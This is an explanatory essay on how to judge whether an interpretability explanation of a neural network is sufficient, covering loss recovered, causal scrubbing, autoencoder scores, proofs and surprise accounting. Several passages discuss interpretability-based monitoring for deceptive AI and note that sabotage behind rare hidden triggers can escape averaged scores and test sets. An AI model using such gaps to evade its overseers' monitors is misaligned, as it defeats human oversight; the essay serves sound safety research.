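# Surprise accounting, proof length and description length as tests of whether a neural network has been explained well enough

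## What a threshold for a sufficient explanation would have to do

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers using other numbers, called weights, to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly over many examples until the outputs are good. A network can have anywhere from a few dozen to many billions of weights, and someone can look at every one of them and still have no idea what method the network uses.

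The research produces claims about that method. Each claim describes an algorithm that, according to the researcher, the weights carry out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that such a claim usually takes the form of a circuit. A circuit is a part of the network's graph of computations, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information between them. One well-known circuit in language models consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information from one place in a text to another. Together they find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, for example, the circuit makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs".

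A claim like this can be true and still leave most of the network unaccounted for, and it can be vaguer than it looks. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching a component off, or overwriting its output, and watching whether the behaviour changes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that a change shows only that the component matters, and that several accounts of what it computes may fit the same result. When researchers remove an attention head, later components also sometimes partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the head's own contribution with their response.

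Incompleteness becomes a practical problem when a safety argument rests on such a claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Anthropic has published three sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical AI system that may be able to deceive its testers, and one of them relies on mechanistic interpretability. The imagined developers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They identify the features associated with deception or harmful plans and end any session in which the worst of these become active. This works only if harmful reasoning always activates a flagged feature, so the developers have to show that their feature learning is "comprehensive enough". They test the method on three models deliberately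 built to misbehave and estimate how much data it takes to find the feature behind a planted trigger. The sketch gives no number for "enough", and Anthropic concedes that missing features seem hard to deal with. It presents the sketches as a thought experiment and says that none of the three fully succeeds. The difficulty is not limited to this sketch, because a developer could explain 95% of what a model does and still have no safety case if the sabotage is in the other 5%.

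Most researchers report a percentage. They replace the model, or part of it, with the computation described in the explanation and measure the share of performance that remains, known as loss recovered. There is no theory of what share is sufficient. Some researchers have therefore proposed measuring length instead, in bits or amounts of computation, hoping that it will provide a natural threshold for a sufficient explanation.

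### Bits, surprise and compression

The surprise of an outcome, measured in bits, is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the outcome had beforehand. A fair coin that lands heads gives log₂(2) = 1 bit. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1,024 and give 10 bits. The surprises of independent events add because their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns products into sums. If a bent coin lands heads 99 times in 100, heads gives about 0.014 bits and tails about 6.6.

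These numbers depend on what one assumes about the coin. Ten heads from a coin known to have heads on both sides give 0 bits of surprise. One has to fix the alternatives and their probabilities (the reference class) before a count of surprise means anything, which is easy for a coin but hard for the weights of a neural network.

Bits also measure storage, and the two measures agree. Storing 1,000 tosses of a fair coin takes 1,000 binary digits. Tosses of the bent coin carry about 0.08 bits each on average, so a good code can store a typical run of 1,000 in roughly 81 digits by using far less than one digit per head.

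*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a study of what makes one account of a network better than another, starts from the view that good explanations use regularities in the observations to compress them. An invented example shows how to measure this compression in bits. Suppose a network takes a number from 000 to 999 and answers yes if the digits add up to an even number and no otherwise, except that it gives the opposite answer on 10 of the 1,000 numbers. Suppose also that everyone has agreed on a catalogue of 1,024 candidate rules, so naming one takes 10 bits.

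The simplest description lists all the answers, using one bit for each. A shorter one gives the rule (10 bits), the number of exceptions (10 bits, for a number between 0 and 1,000) and their positions (about 10 bits each). The corrected answers need no extra bits, since an exception flips the rule's yes or no. For comparison, the table includes a wrong rule that agrees with the network on only half of the numbers and so needs 500 exceptions.

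| Description (invented example) | Bits for the rule | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of answers | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right rule and its 10 exceptions | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Wrong rule and its 500 exceptions | 10 | 5,010 | 5,020 |

The right rule saves eight times as many bits as it takes to state, while the wrong rule makes the description longer than using no rule at all. A better code would slightly reduce the bit count in the middle row. If each number is treated as a toss of the bent coin, with heads wherever the rule holds, the positions of the exceptions take about 81 bits to record instead of 100.

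If a researcher drops the exceptions and reports only the rule, the result is a 10-bit description that gets 99% of the answers right. The 99% makes the explanation look nearly finished, even though the missing 1% takes eleven times as many bits as the rule. Writing the exceptions into the rule doesn't save those bits. "Even digit sum, but not for 417" is a longer rule, so the bits removed from the surprise are added to the description length. The attraction of adding the two quantities together is that the total includes the exceptions either way.

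Statisticians call this way of choosing between hypotheses minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. They prefer the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state it and to encode the data with its help. Kolmogorov complexity does not need the catalogue of rules. It is the length of the shortest computer program, in some fixed programming language, that prints the data. Changing the language changes this length by at most a constant, though for a small object the constant can be larger than everything else. A more serious problem is that no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a 120-bit program shows that the complexity is at most 120 bits, but there is usually no way to show that no shorter program exists.

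Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate both of these from parsimony, the number of entities an explanation posits. Parsimony is the easiest of the measures to state but perhaps the least trustworthy, because nobody has settled what counts as one entity. A single "feature" may be trivial or very complicated, and either way it adds one to the count.

According to *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), a lookup table may be a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Total surprise is the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise of the behaviour given the explanation. This standard departs from the everyday sense of "explain", in which a list of answers explains nothing. It also means that a researcher who settles for the list needs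 some reason to believe that no shorter account exists.

### Explanations, proofs and the work of checking them

So far, "length" has meant the number of bits in a text. Some work on neural networks measures proofs instead, for which the word has a different meaning.

A proof is a chain of formal steps that ends in a statement about the network, for instance that its answers match the digit rule on at least 990 of the 1,000 numbers. One could measure the length of the proof's text, as one does for an explanation, but a short proof can require a lot of checking. For the invented network, the proof could be a one-line instruction to run the network on every number and compare the answer with the rule. Checking that proof means running the network 1,000 times.

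A compact proof is a formal proof of a bound on a model's performance that takes less computation to check than running the model on every possible input. Researchers in this area measure a proof's length by the computation needed to check it, and don't count the months a researcher may spend finding it. In the set-up Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, a verifier program receives the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's accuracy. The explanation does well if the bound is close to the true accuracy and the verifier needs little computation to reach it, usually measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

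A short description can take a very long time to check. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include running time, so a 100-bit program that runs for a century still counts as a short description. This matters little for a toy network with 1,000 inputs, because a laptop can check them all almost instantly. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten pieces long. That is too many to check one by one, so a proof that requires doing so is useless, even if it is only one line long.

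### Four demands on a threshold

A threshold here is a value that an explanation has to reach before anyone relies on it. To be useful in a safety case, the threshold would have to meet at least four requirements.

The first requirement is that the threshold's units and zero point not be arbitrary. With loss recovered, the researcher sets 0% by choosing how to damage the model, so harsher damage can raise the score of an explanation that hasn't changed. Hu and colleagues cite evidence of the same problem in activation patching, the technique of overwriting internal values with values from another run. The results vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and with the metric. Bits are a better unit, and 0 bits means that nothing surprising remains. But the total can still depend on an arbitrary choice of reference class. If the catalogue has a million rules instead of 1,024, naming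 the digit rule takes 20 bits instead of 10, and the total rises from 120 to 130. That difference is harmless in a toy example, but real weights have no agreed catalogue, and a different choice could move the total by far more.

Both the score and the target must also be computable, which rules out Kolmogorov complexity. A two-part count like the one in the table is easy to carry out, but it yields only a score. It doesn't show whether 120 bits is low enough, since a cleverer rule might cover the ten exceptions as well. ARC's candidate for the target is to compare the total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behaviour, but someone would have to measure that amount.

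A threshold must also reject empty and wrong explanations. An empty explanation can be very short or very long. ARC mentions the trivial proof that a network is at least 0% accurate, which is true of every network and takes almost no computation to check. A complete record of every operation the network performs on an input is much longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count this record as a valid and perfectly accurate explanation, but a bad one because it compresses nothing. A threshold therefore has to weigh brevity and accuracy together, since brevity alone would let the trivial proof through and accuracy alone would let the complete record through.

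Wrong explanations are harder to exclude than empty ones because they can seem convincing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and reached seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. If both explanations would pass a proposed threshold, the threshold is too low or measures the wrong quantity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite several studies in which an initially plausible explanation turned out to be incomplete or to correspond to nothing inside the model.

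Finally, the threshold has to concern the behaviour that matters. Much of the work on circuits starts with a capability and a set of questions that test it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that set, so inputs outside the set don't affect the result. This is fine for many scientific purposes, but in a safety case the inputs that matter may be the rare ones on which a model would sabotage its overseers, and the test set may contain none of them.

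Counting bits doesn't by itself separate harmless exceptions from serious ones. In the invented table, an exception adds about 10 bits whether it is a trivial slip or the one number on which the network reveals a password. The count does at least include all ten exceptions, which are easy to forget when the result is given as a score of 99%. A proof can have the same problem if it bounds average accuracy over some distribution of inputs, because a proved 99% is compatible with every failure falling where it does the most damage.

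## Percentage of loss recovered, the convention in use

The loss of a language model is the surprise of the word piece that actually comes next, averaged over a body of text. Researchers usually compute it with natural logarithms instead of base 2, which gives a unit called the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. To score an explanation they need three losses: that of the original model, that of the model with the explanation substituted for some part of it, and that of a deliberately damaged model, the baseline. The score is

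loss recovered = 1 − (substituted loss − original loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

In an invented example, a model's loss rises from 3.0 nats to 3.3 after the substitution. If the damaged model has a loss of 10.0, the increase is 0.3 out of a possible 7.0, and the loss recovered is about 96%. If the damaged model has a loss of 4.0, the increase is 0.3 out of a possible 1.0, and the loss recovered is 70%. The explanation is the same in both cases and adds the same surprise, about 0.43 bits per word piece. The increase in loss is a good measure of surprise, but dividing it by the possible increase makes the score depend on how bad the damaged model is.

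The score can fall outside the range of 0% to 100%. It is negative if the substitution harms the model more than the damage does, and above 100% if the substitution improves the model.

### Causal scrubbing

The most demanding use of this score is in *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published in 2022. Until then, researchers had tested their explanations with whatever experiment seemed to suit the case. Redwood wanted one mechanical procedure that takes a precisely stated hypothesis about a network and returns a single number.

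A hypothesis in this sense is a small diagram of a computation and a list of which parts of the network carry out which steps. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D outputs whether at least one check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another part, C, don't matter. If this is right, A should do the same job on (5, 6, 7) as on (8, 0, 4), since the first number exceeds 3 in both. Pasting A's internal values, its activations, from one run into the other should therefore not hurt the network's performance.

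Causal scrubbing makes every such swap at once, working backwards from the output. For the input (5, 6, 7), D should output yes, so the procedure picks another random input for which the same is true, say (8, 0, 4). To get values for A and B that fit this new input, it draws an input whose first number exceeds 3 for A, perhaps (9, 1, 2), and one whose second number does not exceed 3 for B, perhaps (2, 3, 9). The second and third numbers fed into A come from yet another random input, because A supposedly ignores them. C's activations come from a random input too. The network ends up combining activations from inputs that share only what the hypothesis treats as relevant. The researcher compares its output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7), repeats the process many times and averages the loss.

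The pasted values come from real runs because setting a component to zero, or to its average, can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The effect on the loss may then have little to do with the information the component carries.

Redwood tried the method on a small network that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Earlier work had suggested that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no closing bracket comes too early. This account recovered 93% of the loss. Adding detail about how the first two heads get their information lowered the score to 88%, adding detail about the third instead lowered it to 84%, and including all the details lowered it to 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps (up to 51 different inputs in a single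 run here), so it has more chances to fail.

The other test concerned the circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team examined two heads of this kind in a language model with two attention layers. The model's loss was 0.160 on text where such copying was likely to help. It rose to 0.213 when the two heads received a different, unrelated text, and the team used this higher loss as the 0% mark.

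An induction head selects what to search for, matches it at earlier positions, and copies something from there. In the textbook account, the selection and the copying depend only on the identity of the words, and the matching depends only on a head in the layer below that attends to the previous word. The team tested the three claims separately and recovered 51% of the loss for the selection, 90% for the copying and 79% for the matching. Testing all three together recovered 35%.

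The researchers then loosened the account in stages. They let the two heads use the average behaviour of all the heads below (62%), then the last three word pieces for searching and recognising (76%). Leaving several of the lower heads completely unscrubbed raised the score to 91%, but the hypothesis then made no claim about those heads. The researchers preferred their final version, which treated three of those heads as if they always attended to the current word, even though it scored only 86%. The percentage doesn't measure how much of the model a hypothesis makes claims about.

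A few months after publication, one author wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored something like 95%. At the scores they had, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were nearly good enough for safety work or so incomplete as to be useless. Redwood Research gave up interpretability work soon afterwards, partly because of these results, and few others adopted the method. One author, speaking only for himself, later suggested that this is partly because the method makes explanations look bad, so people have little incentive to get it working.

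### Sparse autoencoders and equivalent training compute

Researchers still use the percentage in a much easier test, for sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder never reproduces a model's activations exactly. To score it, researchers run the model with the autoencoder's version in place of the true activations and measure the loss. The usual baseline sets the activations to zero. Anthropic scored the features of a one-layer language model this way in 2023. SAEBench, a 2025 suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, still reports loss recovered against a zeroed baseline, alongside the number of features active at a time. Researchers can score crosscoders, which use one set of features for several layers, the same way.

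This is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, though the two scores look alike. Causal scrubbing swaps activations according to what a researcher believes they mean, so a false belief lowers the score. Substituting an autoencoder's output tests only whether the features preserve the information that later layers need. It doesn't require anyone to know what the features stand for, so an autoencoder could recover 96% of the loss with features that no one can interpret.

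OpenAI's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders pointed out another way in which a high score can be misleading. Language models improve slowly and fairly predictably with more training compute, so one can use a curve of loss against compute to estimate how much compute would produce a model as poor as the one with the autoencoder spliced in. OpenAI did this for an autoencoder with 16 million features and found that GPT-4 with the autoencoder spliced in was about as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

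The invented model shows how the two scales can give different impressions of the same explanations. Suppose that each tenfold cut in training compute adds 0.3 nats to the loss in the model's family. The substituted loss of 3.3 then corresponds to 10% of the compute, and a worse explanation with a loss of 3.6 corresponds to 1%. Against the baseline of 10.0, these two explanations recover 96% and 91% of the loss, which looks like a small difference between two good results.

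Compute-equivalence removes the damaged model from the calculation, and the tenfold loss of compute is the best argument I know against taking scores in the high nineties at face value. But it needs a curve from comparable training runs, which a large developer has and an outside researcher often doesn't. It also still has no pass mark, so the 10% figure doesn't show whether the features would be good enough for, say, a safety case that depends on detecting deception.

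### Objections to the percentage, and some replies

Redwood's bracket experiment shows how much the baseline matters. The team set 0% by shuffling the correct answers among the strings, which gave a loss of 4.30. The original model's loss was almost zero, and the network scrubbed according to the complete hypothesis had a loss of 1.22, so the hypothesis recovered 72%. But only 26% of the test strings were balanced, and a model that assigns every string a 26% chance of being balanced has a loss of 0.573, less than half that of the scrubbed network. With this constant guess as the 0% mark, the same hypothesis would score about −113%.

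Redwood's reason for its choice was that a scrubbed network keeps the confidence of the original, so its loss is high whenever a swap leads it to the wrong answer, whereas the constant guess is never confident. The scrubbed network still classified 82% of the strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Adjusting its confidence would probably have brought its loss below that of the constant guess. I find this a fair defence of the experiment but hardly one of the number, since a reader who sees only "72%" cannot know any of this.

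The two Redwood experiments use different baselines. The one on induction heads damaged only two heads, so 0% and 100% recovery are 0.053 nats apart. If the damage had raised the model's loss to 2.0, the textbook account would have recovered 98% instead of 35%. A strict baseline suits a study of one small component, and researchers who use the same baseline can compare their results, but percentages from papers with different baselines aren't directly comparable.

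Averaging losses across inputs can also hide errors. If a model has losses of 1 and 5 on two inputs, and its substitute has losses of 5 and 1, both average 3, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss despite being wrong about each input. *interpretability science*, an essay on a personal website, discusses this kind of cancellation and adds that even a corrected score would still be a single number that needs a reference for comparison.

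The obvious remedy is to compare the losses input by input. Redwood Research preferred the average because some of a model's behaviour is noise, and an explanation that had to reproduce every fluctuation would have to explain the noise too. By that standard, a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, would be among the hardest things to explain. This objection has some merit, but an average can also hide a real mechanism. In Redwood's example, a model uses a rule of thumb and has other components that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. If an explanation leaves out the suppressing components, the rule can seem to account for more of the performance than it does. Redwood proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most, to expose such omissions.

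A perfect score also doesn't show that the researcher has named the right feature. If two features of the input always occur together in the test data, causal scrubbing can't distinguish which of them a component detects. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* contains the broader complaint that the method can't distinguish hypotheses with the same input-output behaviour, but a reply there points out that this isn't generally true. If a hypothesis breaks a sorting method into intermediate steps and the network sorts in some other way, the swaps at those steps will hurt the network's performance and lower the score.

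For safety, the most worrying objection is about the last few per cent. Suppose the invented model behaves dangerously on one text in 10,000, and the explanation misses this behaviour, adding 5 nats to the loss on that text. The average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats, and against the baseline of 10.0, the score falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A safety team could compute the score on dangerous prompts alone, just as the induction-head study used only positions where copying was likely to help. But the team would need to know which prompts are dangerous, and it wouldn't know this if the behaviour had a hidden trigger.

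Finally, the score ignores the size of the explanation. Redwood's bracket experiments include the hypothesis that everything in the network matters, which permits no harmful swap and therefore recovers 100%. A complete copy of any network does equally well. In practice nobody submits a copy as an explanation, and researchers usually report the number of heads or active features beside the percentage. But the reader has no rule for weighing size against recovered loss, as with the 91% and 86% hypotheses about induction heads. Scores that count description length are an attempt to provide one.

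Researchers still report loss recovered despite these objections, partly because, once the explanation exists, computing the score takes little more than running the model on some text under three conditions. This remains feasible for models far too large for a formal proof. The score is also useful for choosing between two autoencoders trained on the same layer with the same baseline and the same number of active features. Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed causal scrubbing and is now sceptical of this whole line of research, still considers causal scrubbing's metric the most reasonable one by a wide margin. He defends the complicated procedure because he sees no simpler way to get one number for a whole explanation. These advantages don't establish that a score of 95% is good enough, but people who use the score to rank methods don't need such a threshold.

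### What tested inputs can establish

Every score described so far comes from a finite sample of inputs. Two papers from 2026 examine how far such a sample can be trusted, and they aim for different kinds of guarantee.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study small image-recognition networks and look for circuits that agree with the full network everywhere in a region of inputs. Their basic algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing components one at a time. It keeps a removal only if the remaining circuit's output scores stay within a fixed tolerance of the original's. The ordinary version checks this on sampled images. The certified version joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then runs a verifier on it, a program that can prove bounds on a network's outputs. It keeps the removal only if the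 verifier proves that the two outputs stay within the tolerance for every image in the neighbourhood of the given ones.

| Image data | Average size, sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, certified circuits | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
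| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold throughout the region because the algorithm guarantees it. More than half of the sampled circuits fail somewhere close to the images on which they passed, even though they need only one to three more components, on average, to hold throughout the region. A sampled circuit takes less than a second to find.

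The paper also shows why "no single part can be removed" is a poor test of whether a circuit is as small as possible. In one toy network, the output is the exclusive-or of several parts, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A circuit of three parts computes the right answer, and removing any one of them breaks it. But two of the three are identical and cancel each other out, so the third computes the right answer alone if both are removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that their algorithm avoids this problem under certain conditions on the guarantee they ask for, and they give a slower procedure that approaches the smallest possible circuit.

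A worst-case guarantee deals with both cancellation and rare failures, since it allows no exceptions inside the region. It guarantees nothing outside the region, and the regions are small neighbourhoods of chosen images. The paper acknowledges that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, and the method already takes fifty minutes for a circuit of about 19 filters.

A statistical guarantee is weaker but can be applied much more widely. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study claims of the form "at most three attention heads are enough to carry the answer". One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". They run the model on a second sentence in which Mary is the repeated name, copy the outputs of a few heads from that run into the run on the first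 sentence, and check whether the model now prefers "John". A set of heads is sufficient if the model switches to "John" more than, say, 90% of the time.

Researchers commonly test each candidate set on a fixed batch of prompts and measure its success rate. When the true rate of the best candidate set was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice wrongly passed at least one set 38% of the time with 100 prompts per candidate, and 16% of the time with 2,000. With many candidates, at least one is likely to score well by chance. A running test from He and colleagues replaces the fixed batch and stops only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of a false claim below 5%, however many candidates the search has proposed.

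They also prove that such a test needs, on average, at least log(1/α)/*D* trials, where α is the permitted chance of error and *D* is the information, in nats, that one trial gives for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. For a single set of heads with a true success rate of 95% and a threshold of 90%, *D* is about 0.017, and the minimum is roughly 180 trials. If the true success rate is 91%, five times closer to the threshold, *D* shrinks to about 0.0006 and the minimum rises nearly thirtyfold, to about 5,200.

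The team then audited seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, it registered the claim and a prediction of how many trials the audit would need. It certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials each, and 89% of the trial counts fell within the predicted range. The success rate is less impressive because the team chose claims that a pilot study already supported and ran only those audits whose predicted number of trials was feasible. The accuracy of the predictions seems more useful to me, because it lets a researcher find out in advance whether a claim is worth testing.

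These certificates cover only prompts drawn from the same templates as the test, so they would miss a rare trigger outside those templates, as an average would. The researcher also still has to choose the threshold. Among GPT-2 models that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training, two heads are enough to reach 90% in every model, but some models need three to reach 95%. In one of these models, the number needed for 95% went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while performance on the task hardly changed.

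## Surprise accounting worked through on a Boolean circuit

In June 2024, ARC proposed surprise accounting, a way of scoring explanations that comes with a rule for when to stop looking for a better one. The score is the total surprise, which is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

An explanation is surprising to the extent that it relies on facts about the network that could easily have been different. ARC also describes this surprise as the number of free parameters in the explanation. The network's behaviour is surprising to the extent that someone who knew only the explanation would not expect it.

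Both quantities are in bits because both are logarithms of probabilities. A fact with two equally likely alternatives counts for 1 bit, the same as an output that the explanation predicts with 50% probability. An extra fact is therefore worth including if it removes more bits from the behaviour than it adds to the explanation. ARC compares the two quantities to the length of a proof and the tightness of the bound it proves, but those can't be added together because length is measured in computation and tightness in percentage of accuracy.

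Statisticians have used a similar sum since 1978, when Gideon Schwarz published the Bayesian information criterion, a formula for choosing between statistical models. Converted to bits and halved, it is

½ *k* log₂ *n* + log₂(1/*L*)

where *k* is the number of parameters in the model, *n* is the number of observations, and *L* is the probability that the model gives to the data once someone has fitted the parameters. With 256 observations, each parameter costs 4 bits, so an extra parameter has to make the data at least 16 times as probable to be worth having. The price rises slowly with the number of observations because more data justify stating a parameter more precisely. In ARC's main example the parameters are yes-or-no choices, which cost 1 bit each however much data there is.

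### Four explanations of one circuit

The example is a Boolean circuit, a network of gates whose inputs and outputs are all either TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The top half of the circuit reduces eight inputs to one value through three layers of AND or OR gates, with four gates in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third. The bottom half has the same shape and receives the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. Some of the wires also have NOT gates. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, even though the arrangement of its gates looks random.

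A researcher who has noticed nothing about the gates has no reason to expect TRUE over FALSE. Each output then adds 1 bit of surprise, for a total of 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

ARC calls a best guess of this kind a heuristic estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. The sum of these twenty digits is fixed, but someone who hasn't worked any of them out should guess 4.5 for each digit and 90 for the sum. If they learn that the first digit is 5, they should change the guess to 90.5, and once they know all twenty they will have the true sum, 78. Each guess assumes that the digits not yet worked out follow no pattern. ARC likewise updates its guess about the circuit with each new observation.

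The easiest observation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this takes 1 bit to state. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, so each TRUE has a probability of 0.75 and carries only about 0.415 bits of surprise. The total is 1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits. One bit of explanation has removed almost 150 bits of surprise, but it is far from a proof, because someone who knew only this fact would expect about 64 of the 256 outputs to be FALSE.

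Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the NOT gates on these pairs follow a pattern. In the eight pairs that come straight from the circuit's inputs, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT gate. In the six pairs further along, either both wires have one or neither does, and the same is true of the two wires entering the final gate. Each of these 15 facts had an even chance of being false, so together they add 15 bits of surprise.

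This pattern means that the two wires in each of the first eight pairs always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If one gate of a pair is an AND and its counterpart is an OR, their outputs remain opposite, but if both are the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. The researcher hasn't yet compared the gates and gives each possibility an even chance, so the correlation roughly halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 after three layers. The final OR gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which is a little rarer if the inputs tend to disagree. The probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the total becomes 16 + 256 log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

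The last observation is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This holds for seven pairs of gates and costs 7 bits, and it settles the matter. De Morgan's laws are two rules of logic:

NOT (*a* AND *b*) = (NOT *a*) OR (NOT *b*)

NOT (*a* OR *b*) = (NOT *a*) AND (NOT *b*)

If an AND gate and an OR gate receive opposite inputs, their outputs are also opposite. The wires in the first layer carry opposite values, and the gates keep them opposite, as do the later NOT gates, because they come in pairs. The final OR gate therefore always receives one TRUE and one FALSE, and outputs TRUE. This leaves 0 bits of surprise in the behaviour, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

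| What the researcher has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise of the behaviour | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR gate and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All of this and the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits of surprise to the explanation and removes 15.08 bits elsewhere, so on its own it barely reduces the total. It becomes useful only when the researcher also sees the pattern of AND and OR gates. For real networks, ARC hopes to start from a generic explanation with adjustable parameters and have an automatic procedure adjust them in small steps to reduce the total surprise. The circuit suggests that such a procedure could get stuck, because getting from 107 bits to 23 includes a step that reduces the total by almost nothing.

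### When to stop looking

ARC knows how much structure the circuit contains because it built the circuit. Jacob Hilton, who wrote the proposal, picked AND or OR at random for each of the seven gates in the top half, and chose at random whether to put a NOT gate on each of their 14 inputs. He then used De Morgan's laws to make a negated copy of the top half and joined the two halves with an OR gate.

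Fifteen gates and 30 gate inputs make 45 yes-or-no choices. Making the bottom half a negated copy fixed 21 of them, and choosing OR for the final gate fixed one more. The two wires into the final gate must also match, either both with a NOT gate or both without, which fixes another. That makes 23 fixed choices, the same as the number of bits in the best explanation. The other 22 could have gone either way without affecting the output.

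ARC generalises this into a stopping rule. If the total surprise matches the amount of optimization that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which applies the rule to small trained networks, treats a match as full understanding. It also notes that the optimization can't exceed the number of bits in the network's weights. For the circuit this limit is 45 bits, so even someone who didn't know how Hilton had built it could tell that explanations totalling 107 or 256 bits were missing something.

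Despite the match at 23 bits, a lower total is possible. ARC says the circuit has no further structure to exploit unless its construction was accidentally redundant, which it was. ARC's explanation requires the last gate in one half to be an AND and the last gate in the other to be an OR. If both were ORs, the circuit would still always output TRUE, because the result would amount to *a* OR *b* OR NOT *a* OR NOT *b*. The explanation therefore only has to state that the two gates aren't both ANDs, which is true of three combinations in four and adds 0.415 bits of surprise instead of 1. A similar reduction is possible at all seven pairs of gates, although the combination to rule out is sometimes two ORs, depending on the NOT gates that follow. This lowers the total to about 18.9 bits.

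One can also count exactly how many of the 2⁴⁵ possible circuits always output TRUE. Let *p* be the probability that, for two randomly built parts of a circuit with the same inputs, one is TRUE whenever the other is. For two single wires, each with or without a NOT gate, *p* is 1/2. Each added layer of gates changes *p* to (*p*² + 2*p*)/4, so after three layers it is about 0.098. A circuit ending in an OR gate always outputs TRUE if its bottom half is TRUE whenever its top half is FALSE. This also has probability *p*, because a random NOT gate makes any half-circuit as likely as its negation. Half of the circuits end in an OR gate, so about 4.9% of all circuits, or one in 20, always output TRUE, which is a surprise of only 4.3 bits.

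Someone who built circuits at random and kept the first one that always output TRUE would therefore need about 20 attempts. Hilton fixed much more than the behaviour required, so it's unclear whether "the optimization that produced the behaviour" should mean the 23 bits he used or the 4.3 bits he needed. A 4.3-bit explanation would be worthless, since it would amount to stating that this circuit is one of those that always output TRUE. ARC's method assigns 256 bits to the unexplained behaviour because its default guess treats the 256 outputs as independent, even though they all come from the same 45 choices. The rule gives a researcher a reason to stop looking for a shorter explanation, but it can't guarantee that none exists. A trained network also has no builder who can list the choices.

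### When a lookup table is good enough

The stopping rule can justify accepting a list of answers as an explanation. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise in the behaviour. Because the answers are unrelated, training had to get each one right separately, which takes about 1,000 bits of optimization. The table is a good enough explanation because these two numbers match. For the invented network that checks digit sums, a table is not good enough, because the rule and its exceptions take only 120 bits.

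A cryptographic hash function is an extreme case, because its designers intend its outputs to look random. ARC wouldn't expect any explanation of a circuit for computing one to do better than treating the outputs as random. The circuit would have a short description, since someone designed it, but knowing the design wouldn't make a particular output less surprising to someone who hadn't computed it.

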